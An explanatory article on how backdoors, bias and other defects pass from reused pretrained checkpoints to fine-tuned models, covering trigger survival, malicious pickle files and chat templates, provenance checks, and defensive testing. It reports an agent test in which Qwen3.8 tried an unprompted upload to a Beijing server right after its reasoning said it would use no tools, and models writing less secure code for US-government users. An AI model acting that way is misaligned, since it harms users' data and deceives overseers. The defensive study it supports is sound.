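# Defects that fine-tuned models inherit from reused pretrained checkpoints

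## How defects pass from a checkpoint to the models built on it

A modern AI model consists of a program and a long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running examples through it, measuring the error in its outputs, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many thousands of times. Pretraining is the first round of training, usually by far the most expensive, and uses a large general collection of text or images. The developer then saves the weights to a file, called a checkpoint, which other people can load and build on.

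Most builders start from an existing checkpoint because doing so costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs. A builder typically downloads a base model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples of the intended task and releases the result, called the downstream model. ("Base model" here includes released models that have been further trained to follow instructions, since builders inherit defects from them in the same way.) The builder can inspect the fine-tuning examples but often can't inspect the data used to train the base model, and any defects that data caused are passed on through the weights.

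### Ways to adapt a base model

| Method | What the builder changes | What stays as it was in the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-feature transfer | A new output layer, which replaces the old one | Every layer below it |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Nothing for certain, though most weights move only a little |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights on top of the base | All the base weights |
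| Prompting | Only the instructions in the input | Everything |

The best-known adapter method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a weight matrix fixed, trains two thin matrices beside it, and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the two thin matrices at rank 8 (their narrow dimension) hold 65,536 numbers in total.

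The choice of method depends a good deal on what the model is for. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that builders of classification models almost always use full fine-tuning, while most models that generate text or images use adapters. Many generative systems therefore still run the original checkpoint unaltered, with a small adapter added.

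### What can be wrong with a checkpoint

A backdoor is behaviour trained or edited into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a mild backdoor by pasting a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and training a classifier on the altered collection. They then adapted the classifier to other image tasks whose training pictures had no square. When test pictures had the square, the adapted classifiers made more mistakes than classifiers adapted from a clean base model.

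Researchers usually score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Salman and colleagues used a slightly different measure, counting any correct answer that the square turned into a wrong one.

Bias transfer is the passing of a base model's social bias into the downstream model. In another of their experiments the team trained a classifier of "old" and "young" faces on a selection with too many old men and too many young women. They adapted it with pictures of women only, in equal numbers old and young. The adapted model still leaned towards "old" when the face was a man's. (The paper uses "bias" more widely than this, for any feature that a model leans on too heavily, the yellow square included.)

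An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a model may label a photograph of a cat "lorry" after someone shifts its pixel values by amounts too small to see. A model can have this weakness without anyone planting it. This matters for reuse because an attacker who can download the base model can work out such alterations on it at leisure, then try them on the models built from it.

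Defects of the other kinds can also arise without an attacker. ImageNet classifiers, for example, associate a yellow circular shape with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues placed such a shape over test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class. Classifiers fine-tuned from an ImageNet checkpoint were sensitive to the shape, but control classifiers trained from scratch were not. Both kinds were trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the sensitivity must have come from the checkpoint.

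### Base weights plus a change

It helps to write the adapted model as a sum:

downstream weights = base weights + Δ

Δ (delta) is the sum of all the small training steps made during adaptation. Each step is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size, times the gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction each weight affects the error. The builder's data determine the gradient, so everything in Δ comes from those data, apart from a slight general shrinkage of the weights called weight decay. The rest of the downstream model comes from the checkpoint.

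A defect survives fine-tuning unless the weight change Δ cancels it, and ordinary training does not optimize for that. If a backdoor does not affect the model's output on any clean example, the error on those examples is the same with or without it, so reducing that error does not directly push the weights toward removing the backdoor. Prompting cannot cancel a defect in the weights because Δ is zero. When only the output layer is trained on frozen features, Δ is zero in every layer below it.

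### The simplest case

In a linear model the argument is exact. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. For the two usual measures of error, squared loss and logistic loss, the gradient from one example is

(prediction − label) × input.

If a feature is zero in a training example, the gradient for its weight is zero too. Suppose a model has two features, ordinary evidence and a trigger, with base weights of 1 and 5, and accepts an input when the weighted sum is positive. The trigger feature is 0 in every clean example, so fine-tuning can change the first weight, say from 1 to 1.5, but not the second. An input with evidence of −2 now scores −3, and the model rejects it. If the trigger is added, the score becomes −3 + 5 = 2, and the model accepts it. Accuracy on clean test data doesn't reveal the defect, because the trigger's weight has no effect on the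 score when the feature is 0.

Weight decay is the one thing left that acts on the trigger's weight. At every step it multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, that comes to

(1 − 0.00002 × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 0.998.

The trigger's weight keeps about 99.8% of its size: the 5 becomes 4.99. Halving it at that rate would take roughly 3.5 million steps.

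The trigger does not have to be a separate feature, either. Salman and colleagues argue more generally that every update is a combination of the new examples, so training leaves the base weights unchanged in any direction at right angles to all of them. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than features. For instance, a thousand examples with 4,096 features each leave at least 3,096 independent directions in which no gradient acts. A trigger at right angles to all the new examples would keep its full effect, while one that lies partly within their span would lose some of it.

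### Why deep networks are less clear-cut

In a deep network, the trigger's signal passes through many layers and shares most of them with everything else. The gradient for a weight is the signal that reaches it multiplied by an error signal from the output side, so a weight that only the trigger activates still gets no gradient when the trigger is absent. In a language model, the closest equivalent is the input vector for a rare token (a word or piece of a word) that never occurs in the new data. This vector gets zero gradient unless the model reuses the same vectors in its output layer, where training also adjusts the vectors of absent tokens.

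Most weights carry both clean signals and trigger signals. Full fine-tuning adjusts them to fit the clean data, and the response to the trigger shifts as a side effect. The response may weaken or hardly change, and it could also get stronger. Usually it weakens partially, and Salman and colleagues found that planted biases carried over less strongly under full fine-tuning than with frozen features. Freezing is worse because the old layers still compute features that the trigger can move, and the new output layer has learned to rely on those features from data in which nothing moved them that way.

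The linear example shows why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but researchers have to measure how much of a given backdoor survives in a given network.

### What rounding does to the weights

Many users run only a quantized copy of the downstream model, which stores each weight in fewer bits than the version its builder saved. Going from 16 bits to four shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, but it also reduces the number of possible values per weight from 65,536 to 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value.

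On a grid with a step of 0.1, weights of 0.41 and 0.37 both round to 0.4. Real formats usually set the step separately for each small block of weights, but they round weights the same way.

Quantization rounds a model's weights, so different models can produce the same quantized copy, and nobody can recover the original weights from it. A full-precision model that passes every test may have the same quantized copy as another that would fail. Tests on the full-precision model are therefore not enough to establish how the quantized copy behaves.

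Quantization can erase small changes made by fine-tuning. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, 0.37 and 0.41 both become 0.4. If all the edits that removed a defect are this small, the defect could return in the quantized copy. The effect also depends on where the values fall between rounding levels. An edit from 0.44 to 0.46 crosses the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.5, so rounding enlarges the change from 0.02 to 0.1.

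### Where a defect came in

A fault in a finished system may come from the base model, the builder's own data, or whoever converted the file afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, similarly divide attacks and defences into those before, during and after fine-tuning. Their experiments show that even purely harmless fine-tuning examples can damage the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In that case, the damage comes from the fine-tuning rather than the checkpoint. They also found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones, so a published attack is evidence mainly about the models it was tested on.

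Conversion rewrites a checkpoint in another file format for another runtime, the software that runs the model. A common target is GGUF, the single-file format of the llama.cpp runtime. The converter has to carry over the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and the prompt template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. A mistake in either can spoil the output even if every weight is correct.

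A builder can often locate a fault by running the same test on the base model, the full-precision downstream model and the deployed copy. The earliest version that fails is probably where the fault began. The exception is a dormant backdoor, which does not respond even to its trigger until someone fine-tunes, prompts, quantizes or otherwise transforms the model. In that case the base model passes the test and a later version fails, even though the fault came from the base.

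### How much reuse there is

Most of the evidence on this comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. In March 2025, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reported that the site held over 1.5 million models and was adding more than 100,000 a month. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covered 1.86 million models and found 191,072 declared links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. IBM's Granite 3.1 has a more ordinary family, with 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the base model's 18 direct children, 13 are quantized copies. These counts of links and derivatives are minimums, because most models on the site declare no parent.

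Downloads give a better idea of use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's own logs, filtered to 851,000 models that accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They then hired annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily used models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. They counted a model as derived if it started from another model's weights, but not if it shared only the design.

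In that sample, 21% of downloads were of models made by supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with known answers), 16% were of models made by continued pretraining, and 4% were of quantized models. Longpre and colleagues give no total, but if these categories do not overlap, at least two in five downloads were of derived models. They also report that models derived two or more times made up 7% of downloads, but their breakdown of the second round of derivation adds up to more than that, so the 7% is best treated as approximate.

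Reuse is also very concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) traced 80% of fine-tuned models to 52 of 4,121 base models, using tags and names, which miss some links. A defect in any of those 52 could spread to many models, but they are few enough for someone to examine them all closely.

Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models received more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, in March 2026, and 151,448 in its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of that report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen itself published 54.

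## Establish where the checkpoint came from and whether the file is intact

People other than Qwen made nearly all the GGUF copies of Qwen's models, so a builder who searches for a well-known model will often find a stranger's copy. Before testing how a checkpoint behaves, the builder needs its provenance (the file's documented origin) and a way to confirm that every later test uses the same file. These checks take little compute because none of them requires running the model.

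### The checks in order

1. Identify the publisher. It is safest to start from the developer's own website or paper and follow its link, because anyone can open an account with a similar name. Even the right name can change hands. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that after an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the name and publish different files at the old address.
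2. Pin the revision. The usual address of a Hugging Face model points to its newest version, which the publisher can replace at any time. Each version also has a 40-character commit identifier, and a builder who loads the model by that identifier gets the same files every time.
3. Compare hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, they are identical for all practical purposes.
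4. Verify the signature, if there is one. A publisher signs a checkpoint by listing the hash of every file and processing the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that list.
5. Write down what is missing: an unsigned file, an unnamed parent, undescribed training data, an unknown conversion tool.

How much a matching hash proves depends on where the reference hash came from. If the builder copied it from the page that offered the file, a match shows only that the download arrived undamaged, since an attacker who replaced the file would have replaced the hash too. A hash from the developer's site, or one the builder recorded months earlier, is better evidence. Hashes also can't link a quantized copy to its source unless someone can repeat the conversion exactly, because the two files differ in almost every byte.

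Signing is becoming easier. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool. The tool can use Sigstore, which ties a signature to an existing account, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log. Publishers who sign this way don't have to guard a key for years. Most checkpoints are still unsigned, so a missing signature is not a sign of tampering.

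A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show their quality. Suppose a developer trains a model on scraped web pages, some of which an attacker wrote to plant a backdoor. If the developer signs the finished checkpoint in good faith, the signature will be valid even though the checkpoint contains the backdoor.

Publishers' own records are uneven. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4* on Hugging Face is a 4-bit copy of a Japanese model. Its model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a model) documents the quantization well, listing the number format, the layers that keep higher precision, and the 820 text samples used to calibrate the rounding. For the original model, the card gives the size and design but not the source of the weights.

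### Parts of a download that can carry code or instructions

The oldest common format for weights is pickle, Python's general way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call Python functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Opening a malicious pickle can therefore give an attacker control of the machine before the model has processed any input.

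In February 2025 the software-security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face. Their files connected the victim's computer to a fixed internet address, from which someone could control it. The uploader had compressed the files with 7z instead of the usual ZIP, and Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face used, did not flag them. The files were also broken just after the malicious part, but Python follows a pickle's instructions in order, so the attack ran before the error appeared. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report. ReversingLabs thought the uploader was probably testing the technique, so the case is evidence that the attack works and that a scanner can miss it, but not that it had many victims.

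PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has blocked most of these function calls by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Builders on older versions could turn on the same restriction, but in April 2025 the maintainers disclosed a flaw that let files bypass it in version 2.5.1 and earlier.

The safetensors format prevents a weight file from running malicious code when it is loaded. A safetensors file contains a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. It has no instructions for the loader to execute. Requiring safetensors doesn't help a builder detect backdoors in the weights, however, because the trigger weight of 5 in the linear model described earlier would be stored like any other value.

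A checkpoint can also come with code. Some models use a design that the standard libraries lack, so their publishers supply Python files. The user sets a flag (trust_remote_code in Hugging Face's library) that lets the library download and run them. The launch command on the model card for Rakuten AI 3.0 (Rakuten, 2026) includes this flag, and many users copy such commands without thinking about it. Loading the model without the flag is worth trying first, since the libraries now support many designs directly. If the model needs the code, someone should read it and pin its revision as well.

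The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program, stored with the tokenizer or inside a GGUF file, that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. Because a template can contain conditions, an attacker could write one that adds a hidden instruction whenever the user mentions a certain subject. The model would then behave as if it had a backdoor, although its weights were clean. In 2024 researchers found that a malicious template could also execute commands on the computer running the model, because llama-cpp-python, a popular way to run GGUF files from Python, did not isolate templates. The maintainers fixed this. Since a template is readable text, the builder can compare it line by line with the one in the developer's original release.

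### Finding an undeclared parent

A verified file may still be a modified copy of another model, with that model's defects. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face have a documented parent model. For the rest, a builder has three sources of evidence about the model's origin.

The quickest way to check a checkpoint's origin is to compare configuration files, which list the model type and the number and sizes of the layers. A match shows that two models have the same design, but not that one started from the other's weights, because anyone can train a published design from scratch.

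Comparing the weights is much stronger. Take the same matrix from both models, treat each as a long list of numbers, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two unrelated random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 it typically differs from zero by about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Now suppose fine-tuning added a change Δ one-twentieth the size of the base weights and at right angles to them. The cosine between parent and child is then

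1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

The weights of independently trained networks are not completely unrelated, but a model and its parent are usually so much more similar that little doubt remains. Very long further training makes this difference smaller. Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can also reorder the units inside a layer and make the matching change in the next layer, which leaves the outputs the same but makes an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights useless. An investigator then has to match up the units first, or use quantities that reordering doesn't affect, such as a matrix's singular values.

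Matching summary statistics are weaker evidence of a shared origin than matching weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between attention-layer statistics in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had reused Qwen. Huawei denied it. Two separately trained networks might have similar statistics, but a near-exact match across billions of individual weights can only be explained by a common origin.

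If the weights are not available, provenance has to be tested from the models' outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave two models the same prompts and counted how often they produced the same next token. They called one a descendant of the other if the two agreed significantly more often than unrelated models did. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs they flagged were actually related, and they found 80–90% of all related pairs. The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for models a hundred times that size. Because the test misses 10–20% of related pairs, a negative result is also weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

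### Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) said the model had about 700 billion parameters and drew on "the best from the open source community", but did not name a parent model. Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) reported that Rakuten had built on a model from that community and that a government programme had subsidized part of the training cost.

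According to the technology blog KOCPC, users soon opened the configuration file and found the model type "deepseek_v3", with 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168, the same as in DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, which relays a report from the Chinese outlet Guancha, says that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence file and uploaded a notice with DeepSeek's copyright line after users pointed this out. Rakuten had not responded publicly at that point.

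DeepSeek V3 is very likely the parent, given the model's configuration, the copyright notice and Rakuten's own account of its starting point, but Rakuten did not confirm this in its announcement. The configuration alone would also fit a model that Rakuten had trained from scratch on DeepSeek's design. Both sets of weights are public, so comparing them could settle the matter. The model's answers are poor evidence of its origin. Some users took it as a clue that the model gave China's claim to a disputed group of islands alongside Japan's, but any model trained on a broad range of text might do the same.

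DeepSeek's licence allows this kind of reuse, so a builder's main problem is not knowing what to test. Sakana AI, another Japanese company, has said that its Namazu models are built on DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss 120B. Lautier reported in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that the DeepSeek base refused 72% of politically sensitive questions and that Sakana's further training cut this to almost zero. Anyone who builds on the DeepSeek-based Namazu model therefore knows to check whether the refusals come back.

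### Several parents, and teachers

A model can have more than one parent. Merging combines the weights of existing models without any training, most simply by averaging them. If models A and B come from the same base, then

½A + ½B = base + ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B.

A defect in the shared base therefore passes on in full, while one from A's fine-tuning enters at half strength, which may still be enough to cause errors. Suppose the two linear models both give ordinary evidence a weight of 1.5, and the trigger has a weight of 5 in one and 0 in the other. The merged trigger weight is 2.5. An input with evidence of −1 scores −1.5 without the trigger and 1 with it, so the merged model still wrongly accepts the input when the trigger is present.

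Another method takes the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, called a task vector, and adds it to a third model. A backdoor from the fine-tuning is part of that difference, so it is transferred too. LocalNovelLLM-project's *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* (2026) is a merge of this type, and its name suggests that the sources are Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek's R1. Its card includes a warning that it may inherit bias from either one. According to a note on the card, the model wrote the text and somebody edited it afterwards, so the card is weak evidence of the model's lineage.

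A model can also have a teacher. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, by fine-tuning Llama weights on answers from R1. A weight comparison would correctly trace the model to Llama but would not reveal R1's role.

A teacher model's traits can pass to a student model even when the teacher's answers are filtered before training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that broke the required number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. After this training, the fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. Its students also gave harmful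 answers, even though the team had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and the mathematics suggests why. Write the teacher's weights as base + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about JΔ, where J holds the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same base and takes one step towards those outputs, with squared loss and learning rate η, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of that change with Δ is

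η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait passes, since the step may be at right angles to the part of Δ that matters. With a different base the argument fails, because the same position in the two lists of weights no longer means the same thing.

A builder should record the teachers as well as the parents, and check data from any model with the same base most carefully. Developers often don't disclose the teachers they used. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, some widely used checkpoints have teachers that their model cards don't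 list.

### The US order on DeepSeek

Since October 2026, a checkpoint's ancestry has also been a compliance question for suppliers to the US government. The primary document is notice 2026-21447, published on October 20 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the notice's appendix contains Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which the Secretary of Homeland Security issued on July 24.

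The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. The removal clause also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The purchasing clause lacks those words as the law firm Wiley Rein quotes it in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). However, Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) describes the purchasing ban as covering third-party services too. Even if the purchasing clause is narrower, that may not help suppliers much, because the federal procurement rule, FAR's *4.2303 FASCSA orders*, extends such bans to what contractors use.

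Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they supplied or used anything covered, including subcontractors' products. According to Wiley Rein, they must report anything they find within three business days. Private companies and individuals outside government work may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued separate orders, which Crowell & Moring describes as narrower than the civilian one (*FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026).

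The scope of "developed using" is unclear. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) cites The Register, a technology news site, for the point that the phrase might cover access through an online service, or even any program written with DeepSeek's help. A model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights easily fits the phrase, and so would Rakuten AI 3.0 if the reports about it are right. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a Llama model that another company trained on R1's answers, because that model contains no DeepSeek weights.

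The department's reasons mostly concern data that reaches servers in China, which is not a risk for a copy that runs on an agency's own isolated machines. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, therefore considers the order too broad, Tamindir reports. But the department also warned, as quoted by Reuters, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and running a model locally does not remove a defect in its weights. A contractor whose supplier names no parent model can check the configuration file first and, if the design matches one of DeepSeek's, compare the weights.

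## Test the base model for undeclared behaviour

Once a builder knows which model a file contains, they can then test it for behaviour its publisher hasn't described. Most published evidence on hidden behaviour comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, as Salman and colleagues did with the yellow square. These experiments show that a defect is possible, but not how often it occurs in the checkpoints people download. Findings from released models are rarer and harder to interpret, as two cases from 2026 illustrate.

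### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere was security-testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 125 billion parameters in its main part. According to NVIDIA, Alibaba had released the model so that developers could try the design of the upcoming Qwen4. The incident began on Friday 23 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*, which cites TechCrunch.

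Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) describes a test of the model as an agent, meaning that it could run commands on a computer as well as write text. The task was to write a rule for detecting malware downloads, and it came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's job. The model ran commands that listed a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short placeholder string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no route to the internet and blocked the request.

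Just before this, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed the attempt.

Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports Cohere's estimate that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 attempts. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model produced a normal detection rule. At such a low rate, one normal rerun would be expected whatever caused the first result.

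### Accident or design

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers mostly favoured the second explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for finishing tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the researchers argued that if those environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. The placeholder string is consistent with this, since programmers often send one to check that a storage connection works, but someone testing a covert channel might do the same.

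Critics also objected to Cohere's follow-up experiment, in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the rest. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba servers in China. A model trained on many such commands will complete one when asked, so the critics said Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it arose unprompted. They are right that the experiment can't measure that frequency, but Cohere said the original attempt happened without a partial command, so the objection doesn't account for that attempt.

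Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its own models to governments, which gives it a commercial reason to publicize the finding. When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw test records and a script for reproducing the tests. According to The Indian Express, one researcher who reviewed the records concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to extract users' data.

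Several security companies then reproduced the findings. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, summarizes their work in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. Cohere had also confirmed earlier reports that the model tried, unprompted, to download files from an Alibaba server in Singapore. Zenity Labs, a security company that studies agents, found that the Singapore requests began with the Qwen3.8 family but found no clear trigger for them. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found that many of the requests involved hallucination. None of the companies ruled out a backdoor, but each thought an accident more likely.

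That is the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far. Not finding a trigger is only modest evidence against a backdoor, because an investigator can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Zenity's result also suggests that Cohere's public warning was too broad. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as saying that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", but the Singapore requests, at least, seem to be new in this generation.

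Willison (2025) pointed out in a post about the earlier Qwen 3 that even with access to the weights, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes, because the training data remain closed.

### Why the builder can leave intent open

Whether Alibaba meant this to happen matters a great deal for blame, and probably for what governments do about Qwen. It matters much less to someone deciding whether to use the checkpoint. The expected harm from the uploads is roughly

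number of attempts × chance that one gets through × harm if it does.

None of these terms includes the motive. If an agent sends a customer's file to an outside server, the builder has a data breach whatever the motive. An invented address may also be unsafe, since a stranger might be able to register it and receive whatever is sent there.

A clean test is weaker evidence against behaviour that someone planted than against behaviour that arose by accident. Accidental behaviour should appear in realistic tests about as often as it does in use, while an attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Since the builder usually can't find out whether any undeclared behaviour would be accidental or planted, a clean result should count only for the situations the test covered.

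### Code quality that depends on who is asking

In May 2026, the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton tested for a different kind of undeclared behaviour, writing worse code for some users than for others. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes the tests. The company ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, using both online services and locally hosted copies. Users posing as developers at a US defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor asked the models to write, audit or modify code. The models produced about 460,000 lines in total.

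In one test, Booz Allen asked each model to build an internal administration console, once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. Three of the four Chinese models produced more security flaws when the prompt described a US government user. Booz Allen also measured how often each model refused to write code about subjects Beijing treats as off-limits, such as Taiwanese independence.

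| Model | Security flaws when the user was the US government | Refusals on sensitive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | About 130% more than for a neutral user | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | A smaller increase | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A smaller increase | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Not among the models with an increase; lowest overall vulnerability score of the five | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Fewer than for a neutral user | 2% |

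Kimi's result is a good reason to test each checkpoint separately, since a builder who judged the models by country of origin would have rejected the one with the fewest flaws. Refusal rates don't reliably predict flaws either. DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused, but its code got worse under the government persona. The flaws are the more serious problem for a builder, because a refusal is obvious, while many of the flaws were in code that looked correct.

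Booz Allen states that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The published findings cover only English prompts. If the company divided its trials evenly, each model had about 560, spread over several tasks and personas, so some comparisons may rest on few trials. The 130% increase is relative, so it could describe a rise from 1 flaw to 2.3 or from 10 to 23. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services, so it stands to gain from concern about these models. An independent repetition with more tasks would be very useful.

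Such a result could also arise innocently, because a console for a government agency might need more features than one for a generic user, and longer programs have more places for mistakes. Program length can't easily explain the whole pattern, since Claude's code became more secure under the same persona. It could still explain part of Qwen3-Coder's increase in flaws, and counting flaws per thousand lines would help to separate the effect of length from any other effect of the persona.

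### Running a matched-prompt test

A builder can run a smaller version of this test on the base model. The idea is to write pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and check whether the quality of the answers differs too. For example:

- Write a password-reset page for the staff website of a furniture company.
- Write a password-reset page for the staff website of a US government agency.

The attribute should be one that shouldn't affect the work, and preferably one that applies to the builder's own users. It's best to keep everything else the same, including the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), the sampling settings and the pinned revision of the checkpoint. Results from an online service are a poor substitute, because the provider may add its own instructions or filters.

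Any change in wording shifts a model's output a little, so the test also needs some harmless swaps, such as a furniture company for a shoe company, to measure how much difference wording alone makes. A model from another developer should get the same prompts. If both models write worse code for the government agency, the most likely cause is the prompt, but if only one does, the cause is more likely in that model.

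Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so one answer per prompt tells the builder very little. Suppose a share p₁ of the answers to one version of the prompts contain a serious flaw, and a share p₂ of the answers to the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed for each version is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

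The formula gives about 290 answers per version for shares of 20% and 30%, and about 1,090 for shares of 20% and 25%. It assumes independent answers, and 290 answers to a single task are not independent evidence about coding in general. Ten answers to each of 30 tasks would give much better evidence from a similar total, though the builder should then compare the two versions task by task. Someone who tests 20 attributes at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, and should repeat any positive result on new tasks before acting on it.

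Whoever scores the answers should not know which version of the prompt produced them. A security scanner can check code first, and a person can then check a sample. For other kinds of work, the builder needs a different measure, such as factual errors per answer or the share of requests refused.

### Logging what an agent does

A model that can run commands needs a second test, because the Qwen behaviour would not have affected the quality of any code. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang advises companies to treat an open model like any other program downloaded from the internet. In practice, this means running the agent on realistic tasks in a sandbox and recording every command it runs, file it opens, tool call it makes and address it tries to reach. The sandbox should have no outside connection, but it can return fake replies so that the log shows what the agent would do after connecting successfully.

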